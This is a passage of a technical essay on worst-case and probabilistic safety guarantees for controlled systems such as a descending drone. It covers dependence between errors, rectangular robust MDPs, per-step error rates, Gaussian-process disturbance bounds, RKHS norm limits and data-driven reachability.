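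Now suppose a single coin toss chose the fixed direction. At any one step, both coin models give a positive error a probability of 1/2, so testing a single step can't distinguish them. But the probability of reaching +10 is 1/2 with the single toss and 1/1,024 with separate tosses. An engineer who knows that each step is fair, but not how the steps are related, can use a credal set. The upper probability of +10 is then 1/2, because the probability that all ten errors are positive can't exceed the probability that the first one is. Assuming independence lowers it from 1/2 to 1/1,024.

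Errors can also be partly persistent. If each error repeats the previous direction with probability 0.9, the vehicle reaches +10 about 19% of the time. The gap between fixed and independent errors widens over longer horizons. After 1,000 steps, a fixed error has moved the vehicle by 1,000, while independent errors have typically moved it by about 32.

### Ten steps with correction

Suppose the controller measures the position after each step and can push the vehicle by up to 2 during the next one, with the push chosen before the next error is known. A fixed error moves the vehicle by 1 in the first step, which shows the error's direction. The controller then pushes by 2 in the opposite direction, 1 to undo the first error and 1 to cancel the second, and the vehicle returns to 0 and stays there.

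If the error can change, the controller can still undo the last error, so the vehicle never gets more than 1 away, even against an adversary. But the controller can't anticipate the next error, so the vehicle is 1 away after every step. The table adds up these distances over the ten steps. It includes a case where the error can take any value from −1 to 1 but changes by at most 0.2 per step.

| Behaviour of the error | Final distance without correction | Total distance over ten steps with correction |
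|---|---|---|
| Fixed, direction unknown | 10 | 1 |
| Changes by at most 0.2 per step | up to 10 | up to 2.8 |
| Independent, fair directions | typically 3.2 | 10 |
| Chosen by an adversary | up to 10 | 10 |

Independent errors do the least damage if left uncorrected, but they are as hard for a controller to anticipate as errors chosen by an adversary. Of the random errors, one that stays fixed over time does the most damage uncorrected, but it is also the easiest to remove.

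Learning helps the controller only if the first error doesn't destroy the vehicle. If there is a wall at a distance of 1, the vehicle hits it before the controller has learned anything.

### Rectangularity

Computer scientists study this question using *Markov decision processes*, in which an agent moves among states and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action. In a *robust* Markov decision process, these probabilities can lie anywhere in an *uncertainty set*, and an imaginary opponent called nature picks the ones that are worst for the agent. Iyengar (2005) and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) distinguished two versions, as Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) recount in their survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. In the static version, nature must choose the same probabilities each time the agent takes the same action in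 the same state, while in the dynamic version it can choose new ones each time.

Both groups worked with *rectangular* uncertainty sets, which are products of separate sets 𝒫(*s*, *a*), one for each state *s* and action *a*. Nature then makes a new choice at each state and action, and no choice limits any other.

This is what makes dynamic programming work. Let V_k(*s*) be the highest probability of avoiding failure for *k* more steps that the agent can guarantee from state *s*. It is always 0 in failure states, and V_0 is 1 everywhere else. From any other state,

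V_{k+1}(*s*) = max over *a*, min over P in 𝒫(*s*, *a*), of Σ P(*s*′) · V_k(*s*′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′. The minimum concerns one state and one action, so a computer can find it without keeping track of nature's other choices. (The differential game relies on the same freedom, since the disturbance can take any value in D(*x*) at each moment.) If the choices were linked, the worst choice in one state would depend on the choices in all the others.

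Grand-Clément (2026) shows in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for a single given policy can be NP-hard. The proof takes a problem known to be hard, deciding whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once, and turns it into a question about a worst-case reward. Grand-Clément also argues that rectangularity is, in a certain sense, the weakest assumption that keeps the problem manageable.

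The drawback is that a rectangular model can be far too conservative about a fixed unknown. Suppose a drone flies to a customer and back, using 40% of its battery each way in still air. A headwind adds 15 percentage points to a leg and a tailwind saves 10. If the wind blows steadily along the route, the trip uses 85% of the battery whichever way it blows. But the two legs involve different states, so a rectangular model allows a headwind on both, which would use 110%. The engineer therefore can't use the model to prove that the drone will get home, even though it would in either steady wind.

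If the drone can measure the wind on the way out, the engineer can add the measurement to the state and let the set for the return leg depend on it. If the drone gets only noisy evidence about the wind, the state has to include all the information gathered so far, which usually makes the problem much larger.

### What learning is worth against each kind of nature

One of Grand-Clément's examples makes it possible to put numbers on this. In each round an agent picks one of two actions. One leads to a good state worth 1 point and the other to a bad state worth nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The notes give less weight to later rewards. Counting ten rounds equally, the agent can guarantee these expected totals:

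- 9.5 points if nature assigns the actions once. The agent guesses in the first round and knows the answer from then on.
- 5 points if nature can swap them before each round without seeing the agent's choice. The agent does best by tossing a coin every time, and its past observations are worthless.
- 0 points if the set is fully rectangular, because nature can then make both actions lead to the bad state.

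Widening a set to make it convex can also make learning useless. A credal set over whole histories may include a single coin toss that decides which action leads to the good state in all ten rounds, and the agent still gets 9.5. If the engineer instead mixes the probabilities for a single round, the set includes a world where each action leads to the good state with probability one half in every round. The agent can learn nothing useful in that world, so the guarantee drops to 5, even though the world never changes.

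### Keeping the links between errors

Rectangular sets can also waste data. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) points out that the sets that use limited data best often aren't rectangular. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, illustrate the problem with a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. How much each channel contributes is a known function of the rover's position, but each channel's reliability is fixed and unknown.

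The usual method estimates a separate range for the chance of successful communication at each position. Suppose the data show that this chance is between 0.8 and 0.9 where only the first channel matters, and between 0.5 and 0.6 where only the second does. At a third position, which the rover has never visited, both matter equally. The usual method allows any chance from 0 to 1 there. Schnitzer and colleagues combine the constraints on the two reliabilities, which here would give a range of 0.65 to 0.75.

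The resulting set is hard to solve exactly, so Schnitzer and colleagues enclose it in simpler sets. Tighter enclosures take more computation, but every enclosure contains the true system with the stated confidence. The narrower range depends on the reliabilities staying fixed, however. If one channel degrades after the rover has collected its data, the old constraints may exclude that channel's new reliability.

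Others look for linked sets that make the problem easier to solve. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, identify a class of sets simple enough to avoid the general hardness result, and give algorithms for evaluating a policy against them. Zouitine, Bertoin and Clavier (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, study an intermediate case in which disturbances are correlated and depend on time. They argue that rectangularity rarely holds in practice, and report that their approach balances performance and robustness better than standard robust methods in such environments.

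A more radical approach is to let the agent learn. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, assume that the true model is one member of a set and never changes. They prove, without assuming rectangularity, that any policy whose average regret shrinks to zero under every model in the set also achieves the best long-run average reward that any policy can guarantee. This guarantee is weak for safety because a long-run average ignores any finite number of early losses, and they show that a policy can be optimal by this measure and still perform arbitrarily badly at first. To ensure that such learning policies exist, they also assume that the best long-run reward doesn't depend on the starting state, which is false for a drone that can crash beyond repair.

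### A small chance of error at every step

Dalrymple and colleagues responded to the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately. In a footnote to their response, they considered a policy that provably meets its specification over *n* steps in a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε per step. They concluded that the policy will meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

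The probability that the model is right at every step is a product of *n* factors, each of which is the probability that the model is right at one step given that it was right at all earlier steps. The claim follows if every factor is at least 1 − ε, which is true if the error bound holds regardless of what happened before.

If ε only limits the overall frequency of errors at each step, the engineer can add the error probabilities but can't multiply the factors of 1 − ε. The chance of at least one error in *n* steps is then at most *n*ε, so the guaranteed probability of no error is 1 − *n*ε, or zero if that is negative. With ε = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, multiplying would give a guarantee of about 0.37, but adding gives 0.

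The probability of a run without errors can be zero even when an error at any given step is unlikely. If a software fault corrupts exactly one step, chosen uniformly at random, in every run of 1,000 steps, the model is wrong with probability 0.001 at each step but is certain to be wrong once during the run. If the first 999 steps are correct, the probability of an error at the last step is 1.

Errors can also be concentrated in a few flights. If the model is wrong throughout one flight in a thousand and right throughout the others, the error rate per step is the same as if those errors were spread across all flights, but 99.9% of flights have no error.

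| Steps (ε = 0.001) | Guarantee if the bound holds given any history | Guarantee from the per-step rate alone | Chance of no error if one flight in 1,000 has all the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.900 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.999 |

Persistence helps here. A single error voids the proof for a flight, so fewer flights are affected when all the errors fall in the same one. Persistence hurt the uncorrected vehicle because it got far from 0 only if many errors pushed the same way, and scattering them was harmless. An engineer therefore can't call an assumption about dependence between errors cautious without knowing how errors lead to harm.

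The first two columns are nearly equal as long as *n*ε is small, so an engineer can avoid the issue by making ε small enough. For a system that makes ten decisions a second, 99% safety over a year requires an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take about 300 years of operation without a failure, even if the steps were independent.

Both formulas are pessimistic in one way, since a wrong prediction often does no harm. A drone at 100 m can misjudge the wind for several seconds and recover. But a constant ε is hard to defend for a powerful AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues say in another footnote that such systems will probably create unprecedented situations and that developers should *assume* the inputs will shift. An agent may then make no detectable error for a long time while moving towards conditions that its model describes badly.

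### A bound that holds at all times

A disturbance bound is an assumption that *d* will never leave D. If this is true, the safety guarantee does not weaken over time, so an engineer who is 99% sure of the bound can claim 99% safety over any horizon. But if *d* ever leaves D, the proof guarantees nothing, even if the system happens to stay safe. The posterior bounds for the cautious set also hold for a whole run, because they concern one true theory that never changes.

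This makes the worst-case approach look better over long horizons, but the engineer has to be 99% sure that D holds *throughout*. Suppose instead that gusts follow a normal distribution, independently each second, and the engineer sets D at four standard deviations above the mean. The probability that a gust exceeds D in any given second is about 0.00003. The chance of at least one such gust is 3% over 1,000 seconds and 96% over 100,000 seconds, a little more than a day. Since a normal distribution has no maximum, any finite bound would eventually be exceeded. A bound can hold permanently only if something limits the disturbance, such as a maximum on the thrust a motor can lose.

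### Evidence about dependence

The cause of an error is usually the best evidence of whether it will persist, change or average out. A package that is heavier than its labeled weight stays that heavy for the whole flight. Gusts last for seconds or minutes, and electronic noise in a sensor may be nearly independent from one reading to the next. People who want the system to fail can adapt to whatever it does.

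The designer can check these expectations by logging the difference between each prediction and the outcome, then comparing the spread of single errors with the spread of ten-step totals. If the errors are independent and average zero, the totals are about 3.2 times as spread out as single errors. If the error is fixed within each flight but its direction varies between flights, the totals are ten times as spread out. Errors that partly persist fall in between. If errors agree within each flight but differ between flights, the drone probably has to learn something new each time, such as the weight of its package.

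The designer can test whether the errors respond to the system by varying the system's actions at random. If the errors change with the actions, a model that treats the disturbance as independent noise is wrong. If they don't, there may still be an attacker who has not yet noticed the system or is waiting for a better moment.

The system can also keep checking its model while it runs. Wang and Si propose a policy that follows the best plan for a candidate worst-case model and continually tests whether its observations still fit that model. If they don't, it switches to a learning algorithm. As the policy's stages get longer, false alarms become rarer and the expected delay in detecting a wrong model grows only logarithmically. The system still acts on the wrong model during that delay, though, and a drone may hit the ground before the error is detected.

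Records can refute independence fairly quickly, but they can't show that an error that has been constant so far will stay constant. A designer can rely less on persistence by splitting the disturbance into parts. The drone's bound of 1.69 m/s², for example, allowed 0.69 for weak motors and 1 for the downdraft. Suppose a test in a windless hangar shows that this drone's motors lose 0.3 m/s², give or take 0.1. The designer can then replace 0.69 with 0.4 and keep 1 m/s² for the downdraft, which reduces the stopping height from about 3.5 m to about 3.1 m. This is safe as long as the motors perform in flight as they did in the hangar, which they may not if they overheat.

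## Turning a Bayesian posterior into a disturbance bound

The designer turned the hangar test's estimate of 0.3 ± 0.1 m/s² into a hard limit of 0.4 m/s². Some control researchers do this systematically. They infer a posterior over the unknown part of the dynamics, choose a region that contains a set share of the probability, and use that region as the disturbance bound in the worst-case analysis. The resulting guarantee can fail only if the true dynamics lie outside that region.

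Suppose wind readings leave the engineer with a normal posterior for a steady downdraft, with a mean of 0.5 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.25 m/s². Then 95% of the probability lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, between 0.01 and 0.99 m/s². The upper limit rounds up to D = 1 m/s², so the drone can start braking from 4 m/s at a height of about 2.67 m. If the bound had to cover more of the probability, the drone would need to start braking higher.

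| Probability inside the interval | Upper limit (m/s²) | Height needed to stop from 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.99 | 2.66 m |
| 99% | 1.14 | 2.80 m |
| 99.9% | 1.32 | 2.99 m |
| 99.9999% | 1.72 | 3.51 m |

Dividing the excluded probability by 50,000 adds less than a metre, because a normal distribution has very thin tails. But the engineer's readings provide less evidence about the tails than about the rest of the distribution, and if strong downdrafts are more common than a normal distribution allows, the excluded probabilities in the last rows are far too low.

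### A Gaussian process for the model error

Fisac and colleagues assume that the model error is an unknown but deterministic function of the state, *d*(*x*), so a quadrotor has the same error whenever it returns to the same height and speed. They also assume that the function is *Lipschitz*, meaning there is a finite limit on how fast it changes from one state to the next.

Their posterior is a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite list of points are jointly normal. The engineer specifies a mean and a *kernel*, which gives the covariance between the values at any two points. Fisac and colleagues used a mean of zero and the squared exponential kernel. For a function of height alone, this is

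*k*(*h*, *h*′) = *s*² · exp(−(*h* − *h*′)²/(2ℓ²)),

where *s* is the prior standard deviation and the *length-scale* ℓ determines how quickly the errors at two heights become unrelated as the distance between them grows.

The vehicle gets its data by subtracting the acceleration that its model predicts from the acceleration it measures. What remains is a noisy reading of *d*. After one reading *y* at height *h*₁, with noise variance σ² and a constant prior mean *m*, the posterior at any other height *h* has

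mean = *m* + (*y* − *m*) · *k*(*h*, *h*₁)/(*s*² + σ²),

variance = *s*² − *k*(*h*, *h*₁)²/(*s*² + σ²).

With more readings, vectors and matrices take the place of these numbers, but the calculation has the same form.

Suppose the drone's prior has a mean of 1 m/s², a standard deviation of 1 m/s² and a length-scale of 2 m. On an earlier, slower descent, the drone took one reading of 0.47 m/s² at 3 m, with a noise standard deviation of 0.26 m/s².

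| Height | Posterior mean (m/s²) | Posterior standard deviation | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 2 m | 0.56 | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| 1 m | 0.70 | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 0 m | 0.84 | 0.95 | 2.7 |

The interval is narrow near the reading and widens towards the prior's interval further away. Reachability analysis uses the interval at each state as D(*x*). Before the reading, the upper limit was 2.96 m/s² at every height and the drone needed 7.7 m to stop from 4 m/s. With the limits in the table, and similar limits just above 3 m, it needs about 3.6 m.

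If the disturbance has several components, Fisac and colleagues give each one its own interval and combine the intervals into a box. They widen each interval so that the box as a whole has the chosen probability *p* of containing *d*(*x*).

The analysis is conservative because it lets the opponent in the game choose a new value from the interval every time the vehicle passes through a state, even though it assumes the true error there never changes. For conditions that drift slowly, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as another input to the Gaussian process, so that old readings count for less.

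### Checking the bound during flight

Each new D(*x*) requires solving the game again, which took about two seconds on their quadrotor and can take minutes or longer on other systems. Until the new solution is ready, the filter uses the old bound, which new measurements may already contradict.

Fisac and colleagues therefore track the *local confidence* λ(*x*), the posterior probability that *d*(*x*) lies in D(*x*) at the vehicle's current state, given all readings so far. Immediately after an update, λ equals *p* everywhere. The designer picks a threshold λ₀ below *p*. The learning controller controls the vehicle while V(*x*) is positive and λ(*x*) is above λ₀. Otherwise, the filter applies the safe action.

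At 3 m, the drone's bound runs from about 0 to 1 m/s². If further readings move the posterior there to a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, λ is about 83%. If the mean is instead 1.1, λ drops to about 30%, and a filter with a threshold of 70% starts braking. An unexpected updraft would also lower λ because it lies outside the interval, even though it helps the drone stop. A threshold close to *p* makes the filter react to small deviations, while a low one makes the disturbance more likely to leave the bound before the filter intervenes.

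This rule gives only a weak guarantee. Under the Gaussian process model, the safe action keeps V from falling at the current state with a probability of at least λ(*x*), but the guarantee doesn't cover the states the vehicle reaches next. Fisac and colleagues also define a *global confidence*, the probability that D(*x*) is correct throughout at least one level set of V between zero and the vehicle's current value. By their result about levels of V, one such level is enough to keep the vehicle safe permanently. But calculating this probability requires evaluating a joint normal distribution over many states, and the numerical methods they cite can handle only about 25 at a time. Checking only a sample of states on a level also overstates the probability that D(*x*) is correct throughout it, because the bound may fail between the sampled states. The quadrotors used the local rule based on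 λ(*x*) rather than the global confidence.

In one flight, the quadrotor started with the same ±1.5 m/s² bound that had protected the untrained controller, then replaced it with 95% intervals learned from its own data. After 10 seconds of data, the new intervals were too narrow and the safe set too large. The vehicle soon measured disturbances near the edge of its intervals, and the filter repeatedly overrode the controller and kept the vehicle away from the floor. With 20 seconds of data, the vehicle computed a safe set between the first two in size and went back to following its path, with no more overrides for lost confidence. During the flight it left the original safe set but always stayed inside the final one, even before it had computed that set.

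So a nominal 95% interval was misleading on its first use, and the check compensated for the error. One likely reason for the error is that the vehicle also fitted the kernel's length-scales and variances to the data, and the posterior does not include any uncertainty about them.

The fan test violates the method's assumption that *d* is a fixed function of the state, because turning on the fan changed the disturbance at the same height and speed. This local check protected the quadrotor in that test, and the vehicle backed away both times its path led into the airflow. It had some warning because the fan's effect grew towards the floor. A disturbance that began abruptly just above the floor would have given the check much less time.

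*Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, 2014), a forerunner of this work, tested a bound that was wrong everywhere. The initial bound was ten times smaller than in a previous flight. With a standard filter, the quadrotor hit the ground twice. The paper's own filter measured how close each disturbance reading came to the edge of the bound, and whenever one came too close, it forbade all states less safe than the current one. The quadrotor retreated to the state it calculated to be safest and stayed there until it had learned a better model. No theorem covered this case, since the readings were outside the bound from the start.

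### Coverage at one state and at all states

When the interval at each state has a 95% probability of being right, the probability that all the intervals are right can be lower. If the downdraft were the same at every height and the intervals were identical, they would all be right or wrong together, so the joint probability would still be 95%. If the errors at ten heights were independent, it would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For a Gaussian process, it is usually between these two values, depending on the length-scale.

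Statisticians call the weaker property *pointwise coverage* and the stronger one *simultaneous coverage*. A reachability proof needs simultaneous coverage, at least along some level set of V, because the drone passes through many states and the filter must work in all of them. One wrong interval need not cause a crash, since the drone may have spare braking capacity elsewhere, but the 95% that Fisac and colleagues use to build D(*x*) is not the probability that the drone stays safe.

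### One confidence set for all the parameters

Simultaneous coverage is easier to obtain if a few unknown numbers determine the dynamics everywhere. Liu, Cho and Choi (2026), in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian Under Parametric Uncertainty*, assume that

*x*′ = Θᵀφ(*x*, *u*),

where the engineer knows the *features* φ, which are functions of the state and control, but not the matrix of parameters Θ. The equations of motion often have this form, with masses and thrusts as the parameters. The drone's speed, for example, might change at the rate −*ku* + θ, where *k* is the fraction of the commanded braking that the motors deliver and θ is a steady downdraft.

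Liu and colleagues give the parameters a normal prior and measure the system's rate of change along a few short trajectories, with normally distributed noise. The posterior is then also normal, with mean *m* and covariance matrix Σ. They keep the parameter values that lie inside an ellipsoid around *m* containing 1 − δ of the posterior probability. Its radius β, measured in standard deviations, is the square root of the (1 − δ) quantile of a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are parameters.

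Next, they need a lower bound on the Hamiltonian. For a given state, control and gradient ∇V, the rate ∇V · *f* is a weighted sum of the parameters. Let *a* be the vector of weights, which the engineer can calculate from φ and ∇V. Under the posterior, the sum has a mean of *m* · *a* and a standard deviation of √(*a*ᵀΣ*a*). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no parameters inside the ellipsoid can make it smaller than *m* · *a* − β√(*a*ᵀΣ*a*). Choosing the best control gives

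Ĥ(*x*, ∇V) = max over *u* of [ *m* · *a* − β√(*a*ᵀΣ*a*) ].

If the true parameters lie inside the ellipsoid, Ĥ is no greater than the true Hamiltonian at any state and for any gradient. Lowering the Hamiltonian cannot raise V, so the computed safe set lies inside the true one over the whole time horizon. The proof relies only on the parameters being inside the ellipsoid, which has probability 1 − δ, so the inequalities and this containment all hold simultaneously with at least that probability.

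Suppose the drone's posterior for *k* has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.05, the posterior for θ has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25, and the two are independent. Full braking then slows the drone at 3.5 m/s² on average, with a standard deviation of 0.32. With δ = 0.05 and two unknowns, β is 2.45, so the guaranteed braking is 3.5 − 2.45 × 0.32 = 2.72 m/s² and the drone needs 2.95 m to stop. A box with the same 95% probability would require about 3.2 m, because it includes the corner where the motors are weakest and the downdraft is strongest, which the ellipsoid excludes as too improbable.

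Ĥ is also the Hamiltonian of a game in which an opponent chooses the parameters from the ellipsoid. The method is overcautious in the same way as a rectangular model, because the opponent may choose different parameters in each state, although the real parameters are fixed. If the control enters the equations linearly, we can compute each value of Ĥ by solving a second-order cone program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

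Unlike an earlier data-driven Hamiltonian, which relied on a limit to how fast the dynamics change, the new one doesn't loosen with distance from the data. This is an advantage only if the features are right. If a steady downdraft is the only wind parameter, readings at 10 m also narrow the ellipsoid for the air near the ground. The theories that all assumed a constant wind had the same fault. The Gaussian process with a 2 m length-scale would still have a wide interval near the ground.

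### Tests with simulated systems

Liu and colleagues first tried their method on a system with two state variables and six unknown parameters. The controller had to keep the state out of a disc around the origin for six seconds. They randomly drew two sets of parameters and used two data sets for each. Each data set was a single trajectory of 20 samples, and with δ = 0.1 the radius was 3.26. The computed safe set lay inside the true one every time. Its size and shape varied between data sets of the same size, since some trajectories are more informative than others.

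They also ran a version with the radius set to zero, which treats the posterior mean as exact. The resulting safe set included states from which the true system could not avoid the disc. An estimate that is right on average is too optimistic about some parameters, so V labels some unsafe states as safe.

These tests didn't test the prior, because Liu and colleagues drew the true parameters from it. The parameters also lay inside the ellipsoid. In that case the theorem implies that the safe set is correct, so the experiment mainly checks the computation and shows how much of the true safe set the method excludes.

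The second system was a simulated lunar lander with six state variables and three thrusters. It had to stay within limits on its position, speed and tilt for four seconds. The data were five trajectories of 20 samples each. Because a grid would have been too large, Liu and colleagues trained one neural network to approximate V using Ĥ, and another using the true Hamiltonian. They picked 1,000 starting states at random inside each learned safe set and simulated the true dynamics from each one.

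The lander stayed within its limits in 981 of 1,000 runs with the network trained using Ĥ, compared with 946 with the network trained using the true Hamiltonian. Exact safe sets would have given 1,000 in both cases. The 54 failures with the true Hamiltonian can't come from uncertainty about the lander, so most presumably come from errors in the network. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's guarantee doesn't automatically apply to a learned safe set. The comparison also somewhat favours their method, because training with Ĥ used four times as many sample points per step and an extra penalty near the position limits.

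The lander test provides even less evidence about the 90% figure. Its prior was centred on exactly the values used in the simulation, and neither test shows what happens when the prior is wrong. Only three ratios of thrust to mass or inertia were unknown, but the calculation counted all 72 entries of the parameter matrix and so used a radius of 9.37, when 2.5 would have been enough for three unknowns. The larger ellipsoid contains practically all of the posterior probability, so the lander was much better protected than δ = 0.1 suggests.

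### Posterior probability and the frequency of being right

The 1 − δ in this theorem is a posterior probability, which describes what the engineer should believe about the parameters after seeing the data, if the prior and the noise model are correct. An auditor may instead want to know how often the method would produce a set containing the true parameters if it were applied repeatedly to the same system with fresh data.

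Suppose the engineer's prior for a steady downdraft has a mean of 0.5 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the drone takes one reading with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. Across many sites whose downdrafts follow the prior, the 95% credible interval contains the true downdraft 95% of the time. This rises to more than 99% at a site where the downdraft is 0.5 m/s², but falls to 41% at a site where it is 2 m/s², because the prior pulls the estimate down. Sites with such strong downdrafts are rare if the prior is correct, so the average stays at 95%, but they may be most of the sites the company serves if it has just expanded into the mountains.

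More data make the interval more reliable. After 20 readings with independent errors, the interval at the 2 m/s² site contains the true value about 91% of the time. But readings correct the prior only for quantities they carry information about. If a drone has never flown near the ground, its interval there still depends on the prior.

### Error bounds for a fixed, unknown function

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, prove a bound of the second kind. They treat the unknown function *f* as fixed, and only the measurement noise is random. The Gaussian process is now simply a way of calculating an estimate μ(*x*) and a width σ(*x*), and nobody has to believe that nature drew *f* from it. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

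|*f*(*x*) − μ(*x*)| ≤ β · σ(*x*) for every state *x* and every number of readings.

The coverage is therefore simultaneous, and it holds even if the system chooses where to take each reading in light of the earlier ones. The multiplier is

β = B + R · √(log det(K + λ̄I) + 2 log(1/δ)),

where R limits the size of the noise, K is the matrix of kernel values between the measured states, I is the identity matrix, and λ̄ is the assumed noise variance or 1, whichever is larger. The user can calculate everything in this formula from the data and the noise limit, except B.

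B is an upper limit on the *norm* of *f* in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This space of functions consists of weighted sums of kernel "bumps" centred at different points, and limits of such sums. A sum with weights *w*ᵢ at points *x*ᵢ has a squared norm of Σᵢⱼ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ*k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ). Large functions have large norms, and so do functions that change quickly, because neighbouring bumps have to cancel. With the drone's kernel, a wind profile that equals 1 m/s² at two heights a metre apart has a norm of at least 1.03, compared with at least 4.1 for one that swings from 1 m/s² downwards to 1 m/s² upwards over the same metre.

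Some assumption like this is unavoidable because a violent downdraft could fit between the drone's readings without changing them, however many it takes. A limit on the norm excludes such a downdraft, as D does more directly in the basic reachability calculation.

Fiedler and colleagues tested the bound on 50 random functions with known norms, drawing 10,000 data sets of 50 readings for each. With the squared exponential kernel, β was about 4.2 for δ = 0.1 and 4.9 for δ = 0.0001, and the bound never failed. For a posterior standard deviation of 0.25, a multiplier of 4.2 would raise the drone's upper limit from about 1 to 1.55 m/s² and its stopping height from 2.67 m to 3.27 m. In a control example, Fiedler and colleagues used the bound as a state-dependent disturbance set for a mass on a spring with unknown friction. The learned set restricted the controller much less than the original worst-case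 limits did.

The kernel also has to suit the function. When the regression assumed a length-scale of 0.5 but the true functions had one of 0.2, 2 of the 50 functions violated the bound more often than δ allows at δ = 0.1, and 13 did at δ = 0.0001. Assuming 0.2 when the truth was 0.5 did not have this effect. A designer who is unsure should therefore assume a rougher function, although this widens the intervals. The theorem does not cover choosing the length-scale to fit the data, as Fisac and colleagues did. Fiedler and colleagues also prove a version of the bound that tolerates a somewhat wrong kernel. It never failed in their test, but its average width was about 95 in a problem where the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5.

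They also noticed that the failures appeared with only one of their two methods of generating test functions. The more common method, adding up random bumps, produced none. A designer who had tested the bound only on these sums of bumps would have concluded that the wrong length-scale was harmless.

### Where the norm limit could come from

Researchers disagree about how much of a problem it is to need B. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based Parameterized Barrier Function for Safety-Critical Control of Unknown Systems*, use a related bound in a safety controller for a robot arm. If the noise never exceeds a known limit, their bound holds with certainty. With M readings, the multiplier can be as large as √(B² + M), which is about 10 for B = 2 and M = 100, although σ(*x*) shrinks as the readings accumulate. Zhang and colleagues argue that assuming a known B "imposes no practical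 restrictions", because designers can approximate it from data.

That seems too optimistic, because finite data generally yield only an underestimate of the norm, as Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) explain in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*. The smoothest function through the readings has the smallest norm of any function that fits them, so the true norm is at least that large and may be far larger. An underestimate is dangerous because, as *PACSBO* (2024) notes, too low a value of B may let a system explore unsafe options, whereas too high a value makes it overcautious.

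Wenzel and colleagues propose calculating the norm of the smoothest fit to measurements on finer and finer grids, then extrapolating to estimate the limit. If the squared norms were 3, 3.5 and 3.75 at spacings of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 m, each gain would be half the one before, so the estimated limit of the squared norm would be 4, giving a norm of 2. They prove that for certain kernels the remaining error must shrink at a rate set by the smoothness of the function, which supports this kind of extrapolation.

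The method requires noise-free readings at states that are safe to visit, and a function somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. It doesn't cover the squared exponential kernel that Fisac and colleagues used, because the corresponding theory doesn't yet exist. For the drone, the hardest condition may be safe access, since the wind near the ground must be known before the drone flies there. The extrapolation would still miss a narrow gust that falls between the points of the finest grid.

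*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) presents an algorithm that deliberately overestimates the norm from data, and gives a safety theorem for it. Any such theorem has to assume something more about the function, because finite data alone can't limit the norm. The survey *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) concludes that the problem "remains largely unsolved". It describes Bayesian bounds that hold at all states at once without B, but these treat the function as random, so they again depend on the prior.

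Many designers skip the calculation. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, examined algorithms that tune a controller on a real machine while trying only settings estimated to be safe. To their knowledge, every earlier implementation of the most popular family had replaced the proven multiplier with a rule of thumb, usually two standard deviations, which voids the safety guarantee. In their simulations, this replacement could cause significant safety violations even in fairly benign problems. Using the proven formula with too small a B also led to unsafe choices. They know of no way to derive B from what engineers usually know about a machine. They prefer to base safety on a limit on how steeply the function can change, which physical knowledge or a detailed simulation can sometimes supply.

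## Bounds from smoothness assumptions and from test samples

An engineer who doesn't trust any prior over wind profiles can't get a bound from the readings alone, because a violent downdraft could fit between them, just as it could without a limit on the norm. To rule it out, the engineer can assume a limit on how fast the dynamics change from one state to the next. Alternatively, the engineer can give up on a bound that holds at every state and bound only the probability that the next flight will go wrong, which requires the next flight to resemble the recorded ones.

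### A limit on how fast the downdraft changes

Suppose the downdraft changes by at most 2 m/s² per metre of height. This limit is a Lipschitz constant, and the engineer has to know its value, not just that it exists. A reading from 0.5 m away determines the downdraft to within 1 m/s². A reading from 2 m away determines it only to within 4 m/s², which is equal to the drone's maximum deceleration.

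If the drone has a single reading of 0.5 m/s² at 3 m, the downdraft could reach 4 m/s² at a height of 1.25 m. The drone must therefore stop above that height, which it can guarantee only if it passes 3 m at 2.47 m/s or less. If an engineer had no readings but knew that the downdraft never exceeds 3 m/s², the allowed speed would be almost the same, 2.45 m/s. Using both facts, and taking the lower of the two downdraft bounds at each height, raises the allowed speed to 3.02 m/s.

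Readings of 0.5 m/s² at every metre down to the ground would be far more useful. The downdraft between readings could then be at most 1.5 m/s², so the drone could stop from 4 m/s within about 2.7 m. But the drone would have to fly near the ground to take these readings, which raises the problem of safe access again.

### The data-driven Hamiltonian

Choi, Strong and colleagues (2025) used this reasoning in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* to build a reachability method that needs no equations of motion. Liu and colleagues adapted this method to systems with known features. Each data record contains a state *x*ᵢ, the control *u*ᵢ applied there, and the resulting rate of change *r*ᵢ. Under the same control, the rates at two states differ by at most L times the distance between the states, so applying *u*ᵢ at a new state *x* must produce a rate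 within L · |*x* − *x*ᵢ| of *r*ᵢ.

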